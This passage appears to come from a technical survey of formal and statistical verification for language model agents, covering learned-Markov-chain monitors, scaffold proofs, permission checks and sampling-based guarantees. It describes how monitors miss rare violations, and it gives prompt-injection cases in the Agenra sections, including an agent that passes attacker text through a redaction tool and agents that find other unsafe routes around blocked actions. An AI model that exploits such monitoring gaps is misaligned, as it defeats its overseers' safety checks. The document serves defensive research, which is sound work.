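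Adding the single predicate x = y ends the process at once. The predicate is true at the start, both kinds of step preserve it, and together with x = 0 it implies y = 0. It plays the same role as the missing lemma in a proof by induction. The checker can therefore finish in the next round or never, depending on which predicate it draws from a failed replay. No method always finds a suitable predicate, because the underlying problem is undecidable.

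Predicates that a person chooses can fail in the same way. For the alternating bit protocol, Graf and Saidi first used the conditions in the protocol's code, which gave a graph of five abstract states that was too imprecise to prove the rule. Adding the two parts of the rule itself as predicates did not help. They succeeded with a predicate stating that the message currently in the channel is the one the sender added last to its list of sent messages. The graph still had five states, but the rule now held in all of them.

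Refinement can also get stuck because computing the best abstraction takes too long. SLAM only approximates the best Boolean program for a given set of predicates, so the same spurious run may come back even though the checker already has the predicates that should exclude it. SLAM2 then looks for a second contradiction elsewhere in the run. If that fails or time runs out, the user gets neither a proof nor a confirmed error.

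### What an agent can supply

The refinement loop must compute every abstract transition, replay counterexamples, and derive a new predicate from the reason a replay fails. It can do all three for a C program or an agent's scaffold, because each statement in either has a precise meaning that a theorem prover can work with.

A sound abstraction has to let the language model take any action that the scaffold permits. Abstract transitions estimated from recorded runs do not meet this requirement.

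Replaying a counterexample on a language model agent only estimates how often the agent follows it. For example, the abstract system might have a run in which the booking agent reads the calendar and then books without confirmation. A tester could restore the context and environment from just before the booking and sample the model's next action 100 times. Even if the model never books, the run may be rare rather than spurious.

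In the driver example, SLAM derived the predicate to add from the contradiction between ¬(x > 0) and x > 0. When a model does not repeat an action during replay, no such formula shows which part of the context made the difference. A developer can guess, for instance, that it matters whether the user has mentioned a price limit, but splitting the abstract state on that guess may not eliminate the counterexample.

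## Abstract models learned from agent runs

A sound abstraction lets the model take any action the scaffold permits, so it doesn't show how likely a violation is. The most common way to apply abstraction to agents is therefore to estimate the abstract system from recorded runs.

### Counting transitions

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a few predicates, such as "the user has confirmed".
2. Evaluate them at every moment of every recorded trajectory. The list of results is the abstract state.
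3. Count how often the runs move from each abstract state to each other one. Divide by the total number of moves out of the first state to estimate the transition probability.
4. Use a probabilistic model checker to compute the probability of ever reaching a bad state.

Suppose we have 100 runs of the booking agent and use three abstract states. In "open", the agent has not booked and the user has not confirmed. In "safe", the user has confirmed or the run has ended without a booking. In "bad", the agent has booked without confirmation. The runs take 1,000 steps from "open":

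| Next state | Count | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|
| open | 900 | 0.9 |
| safe | 98 | 0.098 |
| bad | 2 | 0.002 |

Let x be the probability that a run now in "open" ever reaches "bad". In the next step, the run stays in "open" with probability 0.9, where its risk is still x, and moves to "bad" with probability 0.002. So x = 0.9x + 0.002, which gives x = 0.02.

This is an absorbing chain, because every run eventually enters a state that it never leaves. For larger chains, let Q be the matrix of transition probabilities among the states that runs can leave, and let r list the probability of moving from each of them directly to a given end state. The matrix N = (I − Q)⁻¹ gives the expected number of visits to each state. The probability of reaching the end state from each starting state is N·r, and the probability of reaching it within d steps is (I − Qᵈ)·N·r. In the example, Q is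 0.9, so a run spends an average of ten steps in "open", and the probability of failure is again 10 × 0.002 = 0.02. Within the first five steps, it is (1 − 0.9⁵) × 0.02, or 0.8%. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) uses the step-limited formula, with success as the end state, to predict without rerunning the benchmark how often an agent would finish its task under a different step limit.

With only one intermediate state, the result is the share of runs that ended badly, two out of 100. A larger chain is more useful because it gives a separate risk for each intermediate state, so a monitor can react when the risk rises.

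### ProbGuard: warning before the violation

*Pro2Guard* (Wang and Sun, 2025) introduced a monitor of this kind, later renamed ProbGuard. It takes its predicates from the safety rule. If the rule is that a household robot must not run the microwave with a fork inside, the predicates are "the fork is inside" and "the microwave is on". These give four abstract states, plus one for the end of the task. In the chain learned from recorded runs, the probability of reaching the state where both are true is 4% at the start and 34% once the fork is inside.

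During a run, ProbGuard looks up the probability that the agent will stay safe, given its current abstract state. If this probability is below a threshold θ, ProbGuard either stops the agent or, in "reflect" mode, adds to the agent's prompt a warning that names the rule, the current state and the risky transition.

Wang and Sun tested ProbGuard on SafeAgentBench, a benchmark of simulated household tasks, with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini. They learned a separate chain for each task from 30 runs. The last two columns of the table can be derived from the first two.

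| Monitor | Unsafe runs | Completed runs | Unsafe runs prevented | Completions lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% | – | – |
| Stop, θ = 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% | 28% | 18% |
| Stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% | 47% | 31% |
| Stop, θ = 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% | 87% | 66% |
| Stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% | 94% | 82% |
| Reflect, θ = 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% | 65% | 20% |

A monitor that stopped runs at random would reduce unsafe runs and completions by the same share. ProbGuard does better at every threshold, but only modestly in stop mode. At the strictest setting, it prevents 94% of the unsafe runs by stopping nearly all runs. Reflect mode works much better, probably because a false alarm only adds some text to the run. Each chain came from earlier runs of the same task, so the test does not show how well the method would work on a new task.

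The second test used Apollo, a driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written control logic. Apollo contains no language model, so the test is evidence about prediction from learned chains but not about language model agents. The table shows how many seconds before the violation ProbGuard gave its warning in seven scenarios.

| Violation | θ = 0.3 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
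| Yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 |
| Red light, first scenario | 13.41 | 13.41 | 13.41 |
| Red light, second scenario | 0.01 | 0.01 | 15.15 |
| Red light, third scenario | 6.22 | 9.33 | 21.06 |
| Collision, first scenario | 0.34 | 1.76 | 23.87 |
| Collision, second scenario | 12.57 | 23.02 | 38.66 |
| Traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| False alarms on safe runs | 0% | 75% | 100% |

ProbGuard warned before every violation, but the threshold that gave the longest warning times also set off an alarm on every safe run. At θ = 0.3, there were no false alarms, but one warning came only a hundredth of a second before the violation, and each check takes ProbGuard about a tenth of a second. REDriver, an earlier monitor, measures how close values such as the current speed and distance are to breaking the rule. ProbGuard at θ = 0.3 warned earlier than REDriver at its most sensitive setting in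 two scenarios, later in three and at the same time in two.

ProbGuard also guarantees that, given enough recorded runs, the estimated probability is within ε of the true one with confidence 1 − δ. For an error of at most ten percentage points with 95% confidence, Wang and Sun calculate that a household chain needs between 530 and 100,000 runs. The driving chains would need far more, because the car stays in the same abstract state more than 99.9% of the time. The driving chains would need only 185 to 1,016 runs for a weaker guarantee that covers just the monitored property. The experiments used 30 runs per chain, so the guarantee applies to none of the results above. Even with enough runs, an error of ten points is large for a safety rule, because the true risk could be 12% when the estimate is 2%.

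### AgentGuard: updating the model during operation

ProbGuard learns its chain before deployment and then leaves it unchanged. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) describes a monitor that keeps learning while the agent works. After each tool call, the monitor records the transition and updates its estimates. A background process regularly passes the updated model to the probabilistic model checker Storm and can trigger an alarm if a result crosses a threshold.

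Koohestani's example is RepairAgent, which fixes bugs with 14 tools. A developer has to define the abstract states by hand as phases of the agent's work, such as "understand the bug" and "try to fix the bug". AgentGuard learns a Markov decision process instead of a Markov chain, with probabilities for the results of each tool but not for which tool the agent picks. Storm can then compute the highest possible probability of a successful fix or the lowest expected number of steps.

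Both numbers describe the best case over all ways of choosing tools. The real agent may choose worse, so a safety check needs the highest probability of failure instead. A follow-up paper, *TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026), suggests a warning when the lowest probability of failure exceeds a threshold, which would happen only when even the best choice of tools is risky.

Continuous updates help when the agent changes, for example because of a new prompt, but old observations can hide the change. Suppose an agent broke a rule in one of 1,000 runs before its prompt changed and in ten of 100 runs afterward. If the monitor weights all runs equally, its estimate is 1%, while the current rate is about 10%. AgentGuard is a proof of concept, and Koohestani gives no measurements of how well it predicts failures.

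### Transitions that nobody has recorded

Classical abstraction also exists for probabilistic systems. In *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (2008), the abstract model conservatively approximates the original system, and a counterexample is valid only if the original system can produce the behavior it describes. Building the abstract model and checking counterexamples both require a full description of the original system.

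A chain estimated by plain counting contains only the transitions that occurred in recorded runs. It under-approximates the agent's transitions, so the theorem that a safe abstraction implies a safe system does not apply. If no recorded run reached "bad", the model checker returns a probability of exactly zero for reaching it.

Rare transitions are the most likely to be missing from the learned model. If an agent breaks a rule in 10% of its runs, there is a 4% chance that 30 recorded runs contain no violation. That chance rises to 74% if the agent breaks the rule in 1% of runs, and to 97% if it does so in 0.1%. At the 0.1% rate, even 1,000 runs have a 37% chance of containing no violation. Koohestani acknowledges that runtime verification cannot prove anything about unobserved paths.

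One remedy is smoothing, which adds a small number to every count so that no possible transition has probability zero. ProbGuard adds 1 in its household chains. Suppose 30 runs of the booking agent take 300 steps from "open", of which 270 stay there, 30 lead to "safe" and none lead to "bad". After adding 1, the counts are 271, 31 and 1, and the estimated risk per run is 1/(31 + 1), or 3.1%. Adding 0.1 instead gives 0.3%. The data are the same, so the difference comes entirely from the constant. Smoothing prevents a false zero, but it doesn't give an upper bound on the risk.

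ProbGuard smooths only the transitions that a developer has marked as possible. These form a classical over-approximation if they include every transition that can occur, but smoothing does not add any that the developer missed. In the driving test, Wang and Sun dropped smoothing because it would have required too many runs.

A better approach is to state how uncertain each transition probability is. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* computes an interval for every transition probability, including those of transitions that were never observed. It assumes that all possible sets of transition probabilities are equally plausible before any data is collected. For the step from "open" to "bad" in the last example, the 95% interval runs from 0.008% to 1.2%. At the upper end, about 11% of runs would end in a violation. This result reflects the uncertainty much better than either 0% or 3.1%, but the interval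 is too wide to show that the agent is safe. In chains modelled on seven agent frameworks, the intervals for single transitions were typically about 11 percentage points wide, and the widest was 34 points.

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) computes an upper bound on the probability that an agent violates a policy. It starts from the failure probabilities of individual components, such as a detector for personal data, and does not assume that failures are independent. If two detectors each miss 5% of cases, independent failures would coincide in 0.25% of cases, but a sound bound has to allow for up to 5% because the detectors may fail on the same cases. The bound can be computed without having seen the violation, but it relies on correct failure probabilities for the components.

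### Merged histories that behave differently

More data would eventually reveal the missing transitions, but it would not correct the error that comes from modeling the next step as dependent only on the current abstract state. If one abstract state contains histories after which the agent behaves differently, the chain averages over those behaviors.

Suppose that in the first example, five of the 100 runs are long enough for compaction, and the summary leaves out the rule about confirmation. The 1,000 steps from "open" then split as follows:

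| | Steps | To open | To safe | To bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before compaction | 950 | 855 | 95 | 0 |
| After compaction | 50 | 45 | 3 | 2 |

After compaction, two of the five runs end in a violation, so the risk is 40%. The three-state chain still gives 2%, because it does not distinguish the two rows. A monitor that used the chain's estimate and intervened when the risk exceeded 10% would never act before the violation. The estimate is correct as an average over the recorded runs, but not for longer tasks. If half of all runs reached compaction, 20% would end in a violation.

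The same chain also includes a booking without confirmation before compaction, which the agent never made. A learned chain can therefore both assign positive probability to impossible runs because of merging and assign zero probability to real runs that are missing from the data.

ProbGuard can make this error because it takes its predicates from the rule. These predicates are enough to decide whether a state is bad, but the agent's next action may depend on something the rule does not mention, such as compaction. Wang and Sun acknowledge that their guarantee does not cover errors from a poor abstraction.

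*Measuring the Unmeasurable* proposes two tests for whether the Markov assumption fits:

- The first compares the chain with a second-order one, in which the next state depends on the current state and the one before. It uses the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a better fit and penalizes extra parameters. If the second-order chain scores better, the original chain fails the test.
- The second compares the number of steps to success in the recorded runs with the number that the chain predicts. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.

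In simulations, both tests accepted all 30 datasets generated by a Markov chain. The first test rejected all 15 datasets from a second-order process, while the second rejected none. A Markov chain can therefore predict how long an agent takes even when the agent's behaviour depends on more than its current state.

The compaction example would very probably pass both tests. The state before "open" is always "open", both before and after compaction, so a second-order chain gains no information. Only three of the 98 safe runs went through compaction, too few to visibly change the distribution of run lengths. The tests can show that an abstraction is bad, but passing them does not show that it is good enough for rare violations.

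The paper also describes a check based on repeated attempts. An agent that succeeds half the time will succeed on both of two attempts at the same task 25% of the time if its attempts are independent. That rate rises to 50% if the agent always succeeds on half of the tasks and always fails on the others. A rate above 25% therefore indicates a difference between tasks that the chain has averaged away.

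The complete method has not been tested on real agents. In the main test, a program generated 400 runs for each of seven imitated agent frameworks, and the method learned a chain from half of the runs. The chain's predicted success curve differed from the other half's curve by at most 5.3 percentage points. But the program was an absorbing chain with some noise added, so the result is weak evidence that real agents behave like one.

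### Finer states

Splitting states further reduces the error from bad merging but increases the error from having too little data per state. With n predicates there are up to 2ⁿ states, and the same data have to cover all of them. For 300 recorded steps, three predicates give eight possible states with an average of about 38 steps each, while ten predicates give 1,024 possible states, which is more than the number of steps.

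TriCEGAR tries to find useful splits automatically by building a decision tree from recorded runs. At each point, it chooses the predicate that most reduces uncertainty about which tool the agent will call next. Predicates chosen this way fit the Markov assumption better than predicates taken from the rule, but the method favours distinctions that often affect what the agent does next. In the compaction example, separating the two rows would reduce uncertainty about the next abstract state by only about 2%. TriCEGAR ignores splits below a minimum gain, so it could easily miss one like this.

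Koohestani and colleagues tried the method on 1,000 normal and 1,000 manipulated sequences of file operations, all generated at random. It detected unusual lengths and unusual ratios of reading to writing, but raised many false alarms about the ratios. They attribute these false alarms to states that are too coarse.

Koohestani and colleagues plan to add counterexample-guided refinement but have not built it yet. They would count a counterexample as spurious if it contains a transition that no recorded run supports. In classical refinement, a counterexample is spurious only if the real system cannot follow it. A rare but real violation could therefore count as spurious under the planned definition. They use the definition to decide where to split abstract states, and do not claim that it covers unobserved runs.

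### An agent that sees only the summary

In all these methods, the monitor merges histories, but the agent still receives the full text. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, the November 2026 study mentioned earlier, instead gives the agent only the task instruction and a summary of the history. A deterministic Python program computes each new summary from the previous one, the last action and the latest observation.

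If two histories lead to the same summary, the model gets the same prompt, and its next action has the same probabilities. Merging the histories is therefore exact with respect to the model's next action, and a hidden difference like the one in the compaction example can no longer affect that choice. The task instruction stays in the prompt throughout, so a rule written there cannot get lost.

The next observation also depends on the environment, so the summary is still not the whole state. If the agent is looking for a mug, two runs can have the same summary while the mug is in different places. But the summary and environment together have the Markov property, and the same pair can recur, so a checker can again use a table of visited states. It can also sample the model's response to a summary as often as necessary, even if that summary occurs in only one of 10,000 runs. This makes the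 model's part of the transition relation much easier to examine in rare situations.

In the main comparison, GPT-5.6 Luna attempted 254 household and science tasks three times in each condition. It succeeded in 81.9% of attempts with the summary and 80.2% with the full history, a difference well within the margin of error. With only the most recent steps, cut to the same length as the summary, it succeeded in 71.9%. The summaries reduced the model's input by up to 71% on household tasks and 57% on science tasks. On a longer navigation task in BabyAI, a simulated grid world, they reduced it by 95%, because the summary stayed at about 250 tokens per step while the full history grew to 27,500.

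A language model searched for such a program by proposing and revising candidates, each of which had to be tested with the agent. The searches for ten kinds of task required 5,948 trial runs, and the first program proposed was good enough for only two of the ten. A small omission can also sharply reduce the agent's success rate. When the agent had to clean an object and put it away, hiding the field that recorded which objects were clean reduced success from 73% to 4%. The agent kept cleaning the same object until it ran out of steps.

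For two of the ten kinds of task, the search found no compact summary, and the selected programs kept the last 40 steps. In one of these two kinds of task, runs could last at most 40 steps, so the summary contained the entire history and merged nothing.

Even a short summary can retain distinctions that a checker does not need. In the earlier example of ten read-only sources, a summary that lists the consulted sources in the order the agent read them is different for every order. Listing the same sources alphabetically merges these orders without changing the summary's length, so it is the better format for checking the agent.

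## Checking components separately, and the program around a language model

Compositional verification checks each component of a system alone and then combines the results, without building a model of the whole system. The work can therefore grow with the sum of the components' sizes instead of their product. An agent has two obvious components, the language model and the scaffold, but only the scaffold is an ordinary program that existing methods can verify.

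### Promises that depend on the surroundings

Few components behave well in every environment. Assume-guarantee reasoning therefore proves conditional statements of the form ⟨A⟩ M ⟨G⟩: in any surroundings that satisfy the assumption A, component M satisfies the guarantee G. The basic rule combines two such statements:

1. ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨G⟩: M₁ keeps G as long as its surroundings keep A.
2. ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩: M₂ keeps A whatever its surroundings do.
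3. Therefore, M₁ and M₂ together keep G.

Suppose a sender passes messages to a buffer that holds one message. The buffer sends a confirmation whenever it empties its slot. The property G is that no message arrives while the slot is full. A suitable assumption A is that no second message arrives before the buffer has confirmed the first.

We check the buffer by connecting it to the most general surroundings that satisfy A, which need only two states, "may send" and "must wait". We check the sender by letting confirmations arrive at any time and verifying that it never sends twice without a confirmation in between. In any run of the combined system, the second check guarantees that the sender satisfies A. The buffer's surroundings therefore satisfy A, so the first check guarantees that the buffer never overflows.

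If the sender and the buffer have 1,000 states each, the combined system can have a million. Each separate check covers at most 1,000 × 2 = 2,000 combinations, so the two checks together cover at most 4,000.

The second statement has no assumption of its own, which keeps the argument from being circular. Suppose each of two processes is guaranteed to send a message eventually if the other one does. Both guarantees hold even if neither process ever sends anything, so together they don't prove that a message will be sent. Circular guarantees can still prove safety properties if each component meets its guarantee through step k + 1 whenever the other has met its own through step k, because induction then covers the whole run.

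### The cost of finding assumptions

The assumption A in the example is small because the buffer's safety depends on very little of the sender's behavior. If it depended on everything the sender does, A might need 1,000 states, and the first check alone would cover a million combinations.

In the Turing lecture by Clarke and colleagues, Sifakis judged that compositional methods had not met initial expectations. Finding the assumptions, where it is possible at all, may take as much work as checking the whole system at once. He cited *Breaking up is hard to do*, a 2008 evaluation by Cobleigh, Avrunin and Lori Clarke. He expected any general theory to remain of only theoretical interest and recommended rules for particular properties and architectures.

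His example was D-Finder, a tool that proves the absence of deadlocks. It first checks that each component gets stuck only where it is waiting for another. It then looks for cycles in the graph of interactions between components. If there are none, the system cannot deadlock. Otherwise, D-Finder has to compute properties that hold in every reachable state, which takes more work.

Language models can now propose the assumptions. In BMC-Agent, the tool by Sun and colleagues, agents write and revise function contracts, which are assume-guarantee statements. A change to one contract propagates to other functions along the chain of calls.

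### A model that may do anything

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) applies contracts to an agent's tool calls. In its refund example, the contract assumes that a policy service supplies valid authorization information and guarantees that the agent issues refunds only within the authorized limit. A monitor checks both conditions during the run, so it can distinguish a violation by the agent from bad information supplied by the service. But monitoring does not prove in advance that the model will satisfy the guarantee.

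A proof in advance is possible if it assumes nothing about the model. Let M₁ be the scaffold, M₂ the model and A the statement "true", so that the model may propose any action at any time. The second statement of the rule then needs no proof, and no assumption has to be found. Only the scaffold has to be checked, against every action the model could propose. This over-approximates the model, so the result holds for any model, prompt or malicious text, provided that the tools do only what their declarations allow.

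The earlier induction proof for the booking agent was of this kind, and a search through the scaffold's states can prove the same rule. Suppose there are 50 flights, and the scaffold records which flight, if any, the user has confirmed and which, if any, the agent has booked. That gives 51 × 51 = 2,601 combinations. In 2,500 of them, the agent has booked a flight that the user did not confirm. If the scaffold blocks such bookings and ends the run after a valid one, only the other 101 states are reachable. These states don't include the context, so they can recur.

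### Permissions that run out

Most scaffolds need to track more than one confirmation. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes a policy language and a monitor for agents whose permissions can run out. In its main example, an agent has to send the public parts of a private report to Alice, at most once. The agent's six tools read the report, remove the confidential fields, look up Alice's record, extract her address, read other content and send a message. The other content may contain instructions to send the raw report, use a different address or send the message again.

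The scaffold stores every result and gives the agent a reference to it. In the version with human approval, the monitor handles a proposed message as follows:

1. It retrieves the stored values that the call refers to and combines their labels. Public text combined with confidential text counts as confidential.
2. It checks that two separate lists, the user's permissions and the application's, both allow the action and have uses left.
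3. It checks that the body is public and came from the tool that removes confidential fields, that the address matches the one in the directory, and that a reviewer has approved this exact message.
4. It uses up the approval and one use from each list before running the tool. A failed attempt still counts.

The core of the monitor is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs about programs. Many of the proofs are therefore about the same functions that handle live calls.

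When permissions can run out, checking each request separately is not enough. Suppose a first permission allows one deletion of B, a second allows one deletion of A, and the monitor always uses the first permission that fits. The agent can delete A and then B. Now a developer widens the first permission to cover either object. Deleting A uses up the first permission, so the agent can no longer delete B afterwards, but it can delete A twice, which was forbidden before.

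Agenra can often check such a change without searching through call sequences. It compares the usage counters under the old and new permissions. If every call that succeeds under the old permissions also succeeds under the new ones, and the counters stay suitably related afterwards, then by induction every sequence that worked before still works, whatever its length. Shivakumar and colleagues tested this on 51 changes they wrote. The check accepted all 21 that preserved the required workflows and none of the 30 that broke one. Each check typically took about a tenth of a second.

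A change can preserve every workflow and still be unsafe. For example, allowing two messages instead of one keeps all the old sequences of actions but also lets the agent send the report twice.

### Searching every sequence of calls

Agenra's analyser looks for forbidden sequences by running the monitor with a list of possible tool results in place of the real tools. It tries every call, every way of filling the arguments with stored results, every listed outcome and every approval the modelled reviewer could give. Each permitted call or approval counts as one event.

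| Messages allowed | Maximum events | Nodes visited | Time (seconds) | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 66,575 | 0.8 | none |
| 1 | 8 | 12,334,711 | 154 | none |
| 2 | 8 | 12,334,747 | 159 | second message |

A normal delivery takes six events: four calls to prepare the body and the address, one approval and one send. A second delivery of the same message adds another approval and another send. A search limited to six events would therefore have missed the violation in the last row.

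Going from six to eight events multiplies the number of nodes by 185, or by about 13.6 per event. If this rate held, ten events would require about 2.3 billion nodes and take about eight hours at the same speed. The rate could differ, because the policy allows only one call to each tool, so the extra events in a longer sequence can only be approvals. Six tool calls are few compared with the median of 40 in *Interlock*.

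The search uses about 35 megabytes at either depth, so memory is not the obstacle. It takes so long because it neither merges states nor drops history. For example, the agent must read the report before removing the confidential fields, and look up Alice's record before extracting her address. These four calls can occur in six orders, all of which lead to the same message. The search explores each order separately, along with everything that can follow it. Partial-order reduction could explore just one of these orders, as long as no rule depends on the order.

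### What the completeness proof covers

Shivakumar and colleagues prove that a finished search has visited exactly the states that the supplied model can reach within the given number of events. So if the search finds no violation, the model has none up to that bound, and any violation it reports is one the model can reach. They also prove that the program's test for a bad message matches the written rule about the message's origin, recipient, approval and number of sends.

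A monitor that blocks every call would also pass such a search. The analyser therefore also looks for a useful run, and returns "vacuous" if it finds neither a useful run nor a violation. The report workflow gets this verdict with a limit of four or five events, which is too few for a delivery.

The proof does not show that the list of tool results is complete. If the real directory can return something that nobody listed, the search has not considered it. The proof also does not cover the Python code that translates the policy and runs the tools. The results hold only if calls run one at a time, which Agenra enforces with a lock, whereas LangGraph's ToolNode starts all the calls in a message together.

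### Workflow graphs

*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that can check larger systems because it keeps less information in each state. The tool reads the workflow graph a developer has defined in one of four agent frameworks. Each node is a step, such as a model call, a tool call or a human approval. The analysis allows a run to follow any arrow between nodes, whatever the model writes.

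To check whether an agent can reach a sensitive tool without human approval, the checker removes all human nodes from the graph and tests whether the tool is still reachable. For rules about the order of events, the checker combines the graph with a small automaton that records the relevant part of the history. Each state is then a pair of a node and an automaton state, so 5,000 nodes and a three-state automaton give at most 15,000 states, however long the run.

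The basic structural checks took about 105 milliseconds on an artificial graph of 5,000 nodes. The 18 workflows in the main test had only 5 to 12 nodes each, and no combined search needed more than 24 states. Even at this size, the search found a missing review that ten random runs of the same workflow had not revealed. Xavier and colleagues wrote the workflows themselves and deliberately included defects, so the test does not measure how common such defects are in practice.

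The tool may report paths that the real agent never takes, and Xavier and colleagues did not measure how often this happens. It can also misread the graph. For LangGraph, it recognizes a human approval by the word "human" in the node's name, so it would count a model call named "humanize_reply" as an approval.

The rule language causes another problem. One example rule, labelled "Deploy approval", requires an approval between each deployment and the next, so an agent that deploys once and never gets approval does not violate it. The check that removes human nodes is a better test of whether approval comes before deployment.

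*AgentVerify* (2026) also treats the model as a source of arbitrary choices, within a machine of about 120 states. But its evaluation checked recorded runs, so it covered only the choices the model had made. This check was 86.67% accurate on 15 scenarios. Checking simple conditions on individual actions was 80% accurate, and the difference was not statistically significant.

An assume-guarantee version, which its developers divided into four components by hand, reached only 26.67% and missed 73% of the violations. A valid assume-guarantee proof cannot miss a violation of the rule it proves, so the assumptions or the rules for the separate components were probably inadequate. Dantas and colleagues rate the study's risk of bias as high.

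### Coordination without deadlocks

Several agents can also block one another. In *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026) prevent this by generating the agents' programs from a common plan. A message sequence chart is a standard diagram for communication protocols, with a line for each participant and an arrow for each message.

In their example, a planner sends a plan to a human reviewer and an executor, who work at the same time. An orchestrator needs the review before it takes the executor's result. If it takes whichever message arrives first, it may take the result too early, and the run can no longer finish as specified.

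The developer writes one program for the whole group and names an owner for every decision. A translator then derives a separate program for each participant. It adds messages that send the owner's choice of branch to the others, so the orchestrator can determine whether to wait for a review. Bollig and colleagues prove in Lean that every partial run of the derived programs can continue to a complete one. The proof treats model calls as functions with known input and output types but unknown results.

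The proof covers every program that the translator accepts, so there is no need to search through states. The total size of the derived programs grows at most in proportion to the length of the original program times the number of participants. This approach is close to what Sifakis recommended, a method for one property that developers can apply while they build the system. The proof assumes that every loop eventually ends and does not show that a model call will return.

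A language model can write the common program during a run, and the same guarantee applies if the program passes the translator's checks. In a small arithmetic test, GPT-4.1 wrote a program that passed the checks in all ten runs, but only six of the programs computed the right answer. The other four mishandled a special rule for division by zero and returned −10 instead of 0.

### Permitted actions and undeclared effects

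A proof about the scaffold does not show that a permitted action is wise. The original report policy in Agenra required the message body to be public but did not restrict where it came from. When Shivakumar and colleagues replayed recorded agent calls, this policy allowed five messages whose bodies came from the wrong source. They added a rule that rejects all five, but it checks only which tool produced the body. An agent can still pass an attacker's text through the tool that removes confidential fields and send the result to Alice. Someone has to think of the stricter rule that closes this gap.

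These methods also do not check whether a text is truthful. Xavier and colleagues explicitly exclude this question, and Bollig and colleagues treat a medical diagnosis only as a value that one agent passes to another. A workflow can guarantee that two models compare their diagnoses before answering, but both diagnoses may be wrong.

Undeclared effects are more dangerous because they break an assumption of the proof. In one of Agenra's tests, a tool performed more deletions than its declaration listed. The monitor checked only the declared deletions and let a forbidden one through. Checking all possible model outputs would not have helped, because the error was in the tool's declaration.

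Blocking bad actions also does not ensure that the agent finishes its task. In Agenra's attack tests, an unprotected agent based on the open model Qwen sent the raw report in 15 of 20 runs. With the monitor, it never sent the raw report, but it completed the task in only five of 20 runs, the same as without protection. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of other agents in which 94% of unsafe actions were blocked. In most settings in that study, the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes.

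## Sampling runs with a stated guarantee

Proofs about the scaffold do not show how often an agent chooses a harmful action from those it is allowed to take. The most direct way to estimate this is to run the agent many times and count the harmful choices. Statistical model checking does this for any system that behaves randomly, and it bounds the probability that the estimate is off by more than a chosen margin.

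### Counting violations

Younes and Simmons, in *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling*, described a method that needs only sample runs, so the system may even have infinitely many states. Hérault, Lassaigne and colleagues (2004), in *Approximate Probabilistic Model Checking*, gave a simple procedure for estimating a probability p, here the probability that a run breaks a rule:

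1. Choose an acceptable error ε and an acceptable risk δ that the error will be larger. These determine the number of runs, N.
2. Generate N independent runs of at most k steps each.
3. Count the runs that break the rule. Call this number A.
4. Report A/N as the estimate of p.

The number of runs follows from Hoeffding's inequality. It states that A/N differs from p by more than ε with probability at most 2e^(−2Nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for N gives

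N = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

Lassaigne (2006) derives this formula in *Probabilistic verification and approximation schemes*. Hérault and colleagues had used a weaker inequality that requires eight times as many runs.

For an error of 0.01 with 95% confidence, N is ln(40)/0.0002, or 18,445 runs. If 369 of 18,445 runs of the booking agent end in an unconfirmed booking, the estimate is 2%, and we can be 95% confident that the true probability is between 1% and 3%.

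The formula does not include the number of states. If the scheduler chooses at random, the lock with two processes and the lock with 30 need the same 18,445 runs, although one has eight reachable states and the other 17 billion. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% only about doubles the number of runs, but reducing the error from 0.01 to 0.001 at 95% confidence multiplies it by a hundred, to 1.8 million.

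Hérault and colleagues compared their tool, APMC, with the probabilistic model checker PRISM on the dining philosophers, a standard problem in which processes around a table compete for shared forks. They checked that when a philosopher is hungry, some philosopher eventually eats. They set APMC's error at 0.01 and the risk of exceeding it at one in ten billion, which required about 950,000 runs under their formula.

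| Philosophers | States | PRISM (seconds) | APMC (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64,858 | 0.9 | 56 |
| 15 | 2.7 × 10¹⁴ | 64 | 242 |
| 25 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 2,470 | 531 |
| 30 | not computed | out of memory | 823 |
| 100 | not computed | out of memory | 8,364 |

Sampling was slower on small systems, but it never ran out of memory because APMC stores only one run at a time. The time still grew with the number of philosophers, partly because the runs had to be longer. Each run had 23 steps with five philosophers and 148 steps with 100.

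Hoeffding's inequality holds for every value of p, so it requires more runs than necessary when p is small. The *Statistical Model Checking* page of PRISM's manual also describes a method that estimates the variance from the runs. If p is 2%, this method needs only about 750 runs for an error of 0.01 with 95% confidence. However, it relies on an approximation that is poor when the sample contains few violations.

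### Stopping when the answer is clear

Often the question is only whether the probability of a violation is above or below some limit. Younes and Simmons use a sequential test developed by the statistician Abraham Wald. After each run, the test compares how well two hypotheses explain the results so far, and stops when one explains them much better than the other.

Suppose the limit for the booking agent is 2%. No test can reliably distinguish 1.99% from 2.01% with a reasonable number of runs, so the tester chooses an indifference region, for example from 1% to 3%, in which either answer is acceptable. The test then compares a rate of 1% with a rate of 3%:

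1. Start with a score of 0.
2. After a run with a violation, add ln(0.03/0.01), or 1.099. After a clean run, add ln(0.97/0.99), or −0.0204.
3. If the score reaches 2.944, conclude that the rate is above the limit. If it falls to −2.944, conclude that the rate is below it. Otherwise, do another run.

The value 2.944 is ln(0.95/0.05), which keeps the risk of each kind of error at about 5%. With no violations, the test ends after 145 runs, and a single violation extends it to 200. Three violations in the first 20 runs are enough to reject the agent.

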